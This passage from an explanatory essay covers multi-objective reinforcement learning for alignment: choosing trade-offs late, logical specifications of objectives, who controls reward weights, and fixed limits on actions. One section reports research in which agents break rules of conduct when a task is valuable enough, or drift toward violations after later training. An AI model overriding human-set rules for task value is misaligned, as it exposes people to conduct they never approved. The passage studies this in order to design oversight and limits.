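The method in the last row trains a model to predict a range of possible scores for each answer, then judges the answer by a score near the bottom of that range. An answer that is helpful but harmful has a wide range, so it gets a low score. Somebody also has to choose how far down the range that score should be.

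DeepSeek's report on R1 states that correctness and format had equal weights, so outsiders can see and criticise that trade-off. In the Anthropic data, the trade-off depends on how many comparisons of each kind the training set contains and which answers they cover. Anthropic published the two kinds as separate parts of the dataset, which let the researchers measure the effect. The dataset doesn't show how Anthropic balances the two aims in its current models.

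### The case for choosing late

Keeping the objectives separate lets people see what each option involves before they decide on a trade-off. Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018), in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, argue that ethical, legal and safety frameworks all require decision-makers to consider several factors, which may conflict. *Toward Virtuous Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a reward vector to keep ethical trade-offs explicit.

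In their reply to Silver and colleagues, Vamplew and colleagues argue on practical grounds for choosing trade-offs late. The people who specify the rewards are unlikely to get them right the first time, and priorities change. The engineers who build a self-driving car are usually not experts in ethics or law, and they may not be responsible for putting it on the road. The people who are responsible need to know which trade-offs are available.

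Vamplew and colleagues propose a cycle in which the system learns a set of policies, someone selects one, the system follows it, and an overseer reviews the results. The remedy depends on what went wrong:

- If the system made a trade-off that people dislike, the overseer selects a different policy, and no retraining is necessary.
- If it predicted the results badly, it needs more training.
- If an objective was missing, the designers have to add it.

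With a single combined reward, all three faults look like bad behaviour from a system that was maximising its reward.

Choosing the trade-off late also lets a system refer an unfamiliar decision to people. Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot that gets loose in an automated factory. The system recognises an animal but has never had to weigh an animal's safety against human safety, damage and lost production. It could contact a responsible person, or shut down if nobody answers. If the parrot flies straight into the machinery, the system has to act at once, and people can review its choice afterwards.

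Separate returns make such a review easier. The forum post *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, by Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, gives the example of a robot explaining that it turned left because the route took a few seconds longer but halved the chance of hitting a person. In the four-policy task, the two people who disagree could see that choosing A over D gains 3 units of the first objective and loses 6 of the second. They might still disagree, but they would be arguing about these results rather than whether 0.65 is a fair number.

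A reader of another post, *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, by Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert, objected that a system with several objectives and a rule for combining them is just a system with one complicated objective. The reader still saw two advantages in keeping the objectives separate, since a person can inspect each value and can change the rule while the system is running. Both advantages depend on how the system is designed. A system that calculates separate returns but shows people only the total has neither advantage.

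Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley accept that the approach generally takes more computation, especially with many objectives. According to the 2024 overview, most methods are efficient with only a few objectives, and most studies use between two and four. One well-known theory of human values would require ten. Smith and colleagues add that objectives can combine in so many ways that having more of them may not make behaviour easier to predict.

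### Replacing weights with logical statements

Showing people the weights doesn't help much if they can't tell what the weights will do. Nottingham, Balakrishnan and colleagues, in *Using Logical Specifications of Objectives in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a user may need several tries to find weights that produce the desired behaviour. They propose that users write a logical statement instead. Each objective has a reward between 0 and 1, and a few rules turn the statement into a single number:

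- "Objective 1" has the value of its reward, and "not objective 1" has 1 minus that reward.
- "Objective 1 is at least 0.5" has the value 1 if true and 0 if false.
- "X and Y" has the smaller of the two values, and "X or Y" has the larger.

In their example, a cleaning robot's objective is to "dust at least 50% of the house and sweep as much as possible." The robot scores 0.3 if it has dusted 60% and swept 30%, but 0 if it has dusted 40% and swept 90%.

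Logical statements can also select policies that weights can't. If the returns of the four policies are divided by 10, the statement "the first return is at least 0.8, and the second is as high as possible" gives C a value of 0.3 and the other three policies a value of 0. Many people would find this statement easier to check than a weight.

Nottingham and colleagues trained one agent to accept any such statement as input, relabelling each stored step with eight different statements. They generated 50,000 statements for a small grid with three objectives: staying on a road, avoiding hazards and moving right. On 100 statements not used in its training, the agent did nearly as well as separate agents each trained on one of them. The gap grew with larger grids and more objectives.

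Using the language still requires judgement. It can't express that dusting is twice as important as sweeping, which is easy with weights. "And" also compares the rewards directly, so it matters how the designer scaled them. With rewards of 0.9 for dusting and 0.2 for sweeping, more dusting adds nothing, even if the user would value it. The grid tests didn't involve human users, so they show that an agent can follow the statements, but not that people are better at writing statements than choosing weights.

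### Who holds the control

Choosing the weights late also moves responsibility from the designer to whoever sets them. Suppose the first objective is a passenger's time and the second is the safety of people outside the car. A passenger who sets w = 0.9 gets A, which has the best return on time and the worst on safety. The system has followed the passenger's weights exactly, and the passenger can see the trade-off, but the pedestrians who bear the risk have no say in it.

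The designer is still responsible for offering that setting, choosing its default, and deciding what the passenger sees before changing it. If the display shows only the weight, the passenger may not know that moving it from 0.65 to 0.7 reduces safety by 6 units. Letting users choose is easier to defend when the consequences fall mainly on them, as with the length of a chatbot's answers. When other people bear the consequences, they or their representatives should help set the limits.

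### Limits that should not be adjustable

A designer could restrict the control, for example by allowing only weights up to 0.6, so that A never scores highest. But this doesn't guarantee any particular level of safety. If a new policy with returns of (20, 1) becomes available, it scores 10.5 at w = 0.5 and beats D. The second return then falls from 6 to 1 with the control unchanged.

In *Alignment by Socialization*, Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026) analyse a similar problem in agents that have to choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. One of their agents uses fixed weights and a logistic formula. If obeying the rule is worth 5 points and the task is worth 2, the agent breaks the rule with probability 1/(1 + e³), or about 5%. If the task is worth 10, the probability is more than 99%. If the task has a positive weight, a valuable enough task will outweigh the rule, even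 when people would never approve of breaking it.

Another of Brennan and colleagues' agents learns the trade-off by counting how often people have rewarded each choice in each situation. With enough experience, it matches what people reward, but later training can undo this. Suppose the agent starts with a count of 1 for each choice, and people then reward it 100 times for obeying the rule. It now breaks the rule about 1% of the time. If it then trains in an environment that rewards only the task, it breaks the rule about 10% of the time after 10 rounds and 50% after 100. More experience with people makes a complete reversal slower, but violations begin to rise long before that. Whoever designs the later environment is therefore also choosing the trade-off, perhaps without knowing it. Their results come from a mathematical model and small neural networks, so they don't show that language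 models learn the same way.

A fixed limit avoids both problems because it doesn't depend on the weights. It could be a required level of return, like the thresholds discussed earlier, or a rule about single actions. In *HAVA* (2025), rules determine which actions the system may take. If the agent picks a forbidden action, the system carries out the closest permitted one instead, so no setting of the weights can produce a forbidden action. Such a limit also suits people who believe no exchange rate exists between a certain value and the others.

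Fixed limits can be wrong, and a system can't learn from experience to correct them. Brennan and colleagues conclude that the choice between a prohibition and a learned trade-off should depend on how serious a violation would be and how confidently people can specify the right conduct in advance. For instance, a ban on crossing a solid line would prevent some dangerous overtaking but would also leave a car stuck behind a broken-down lorry on an empty road. The passenger shouldn't be able to switch the ban off, but somebody needs the authority to revise it.
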